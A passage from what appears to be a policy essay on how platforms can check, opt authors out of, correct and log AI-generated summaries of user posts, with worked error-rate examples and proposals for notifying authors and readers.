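*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) argues that reliability must be ensured before publication, because the public is poorly equipped to check medical content. For summaries of posts, that means comparing each summary with the original before anyone sees it.

Such a check will also reject good summaries. Suppose the tenth-of-a-cent check wrongly flags 5% of the 9.9 million accurate summaries. It would stop 80,000 bad summaries and 495,000 good ones, so about six in seven of those it stopped would be accurate. Even so, the platform would withhold fewer than 6% of its summaries, and it could show the original posts in their place.

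The invented 80% is also probably too high for some kinds of error. A checker for contested posts would need to look for omitted qualifications and missed jokes as well as unsupported claims, and nobody has shown that software can do this reliably. Checking with a different model from the one that wrote the summary may help, though both models can miss the same errors.

A platform could reserve human review for summaries that accuse a named person of something serious, and show them only after a reviewer has approved them. Bloomberg Government recommends human review for sensitive topics such as crime, health and politics. Community Notes shows that a large platform can wait for human ratings before displaying a text, but the wait can be long and many drafts never get enough raters.

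Platforms can avoid the need for a check by declining to summarize contested posts. Apple did this for a whole category when it suspended its news summaries in 2025. A narrower version would show only the topic and a link. But a platform may decline more often for one political side, as the browsers' treatment of Breitbart suggests it could, so platforms should publish their criteria and how often they decline. Google falls short of this, since Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that the company's collection of search content policies included neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode in 2026.

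### Giving authors a say

The existing opt-outs mostly suit companies. Stronach's *Study* describes Google's plan to test controls for publishers in the United Kingdom before introducing them worldwide. People who post on someone else's site have no such control, and on Instagram and X they can opt out only by giving up much of their audience.

A setting for each post, such as "Show my words but don't summarize them", would be fairer. It would work best for features that summarize one post at a time, because opting out could distort a summary of many comments. For example, if ninety commenters support a new bike lane and the ten who oppose it all opt out, the summary will show unanimous support. The platform would need to disclose how many comments it had left out.

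Notice would work better if platforms told authors about summaries of their posts. In the invented example, if the platform alerted every author and 5% of those it had misrepresented complained, it would receive 5,000 valid reports a day instead of 100. Authors would probably ignore constant alerts, so a platform could show the summary beside the post when its author views it, with a button for reporting errors, and send alerts only for summaries that reach many readers. An author could reasonably expect to correct a summary's account of what she expressed, but she should not be able to veto an accurate summary because it makes her look foolish.

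### Correcting what people have already read

A corrected summary does not reach people who have already left the page. Chapekis and colleagues found that users ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to Google results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to results pages without one. Few of these users are likely to repeat the search later to check whether Google has changed its answer.

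X has worked on alerts for people who liked or shared a post before it received a Community Note. A platform could similarly send a correction to everyone who saw a false summary it had produced. Corrections of trivial errors would annoy people, so the decision to send one should depend on how serious the error was and how many people saw it. If a summary falsely accused someone of murder, even readers who have forgotten the summary should get the correction, because they may remember the person's name.

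To correct an error or decide who is responsible for it, the platform needs a copy of the summary it showed. AI answers are unstable, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study that found 33% inconsistency in whether an AI Overview appeared for the same query. Bloomberg Government advises AI companies to log prompts, outputs and moderation decisions, partly because a company can use the records to show that it acted in good faith.

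A useful record would contain the summary, the time, the version of each post it drew on, the model and its instructions, and the number of people who saw the summary. An author could then request the text about her instead of relying on a screenshot, and a researcher could measure errors that nobody reported. To reach people who had already read a summary, the platform would also need a list of them. That list would be sensitive because it would show what people read and search for, so the platform could keep it separately and delete it after a few weeks. Summaries that a phone makes from private messages should stay on the phone, even though only its owner could then prove what the summaries contained.
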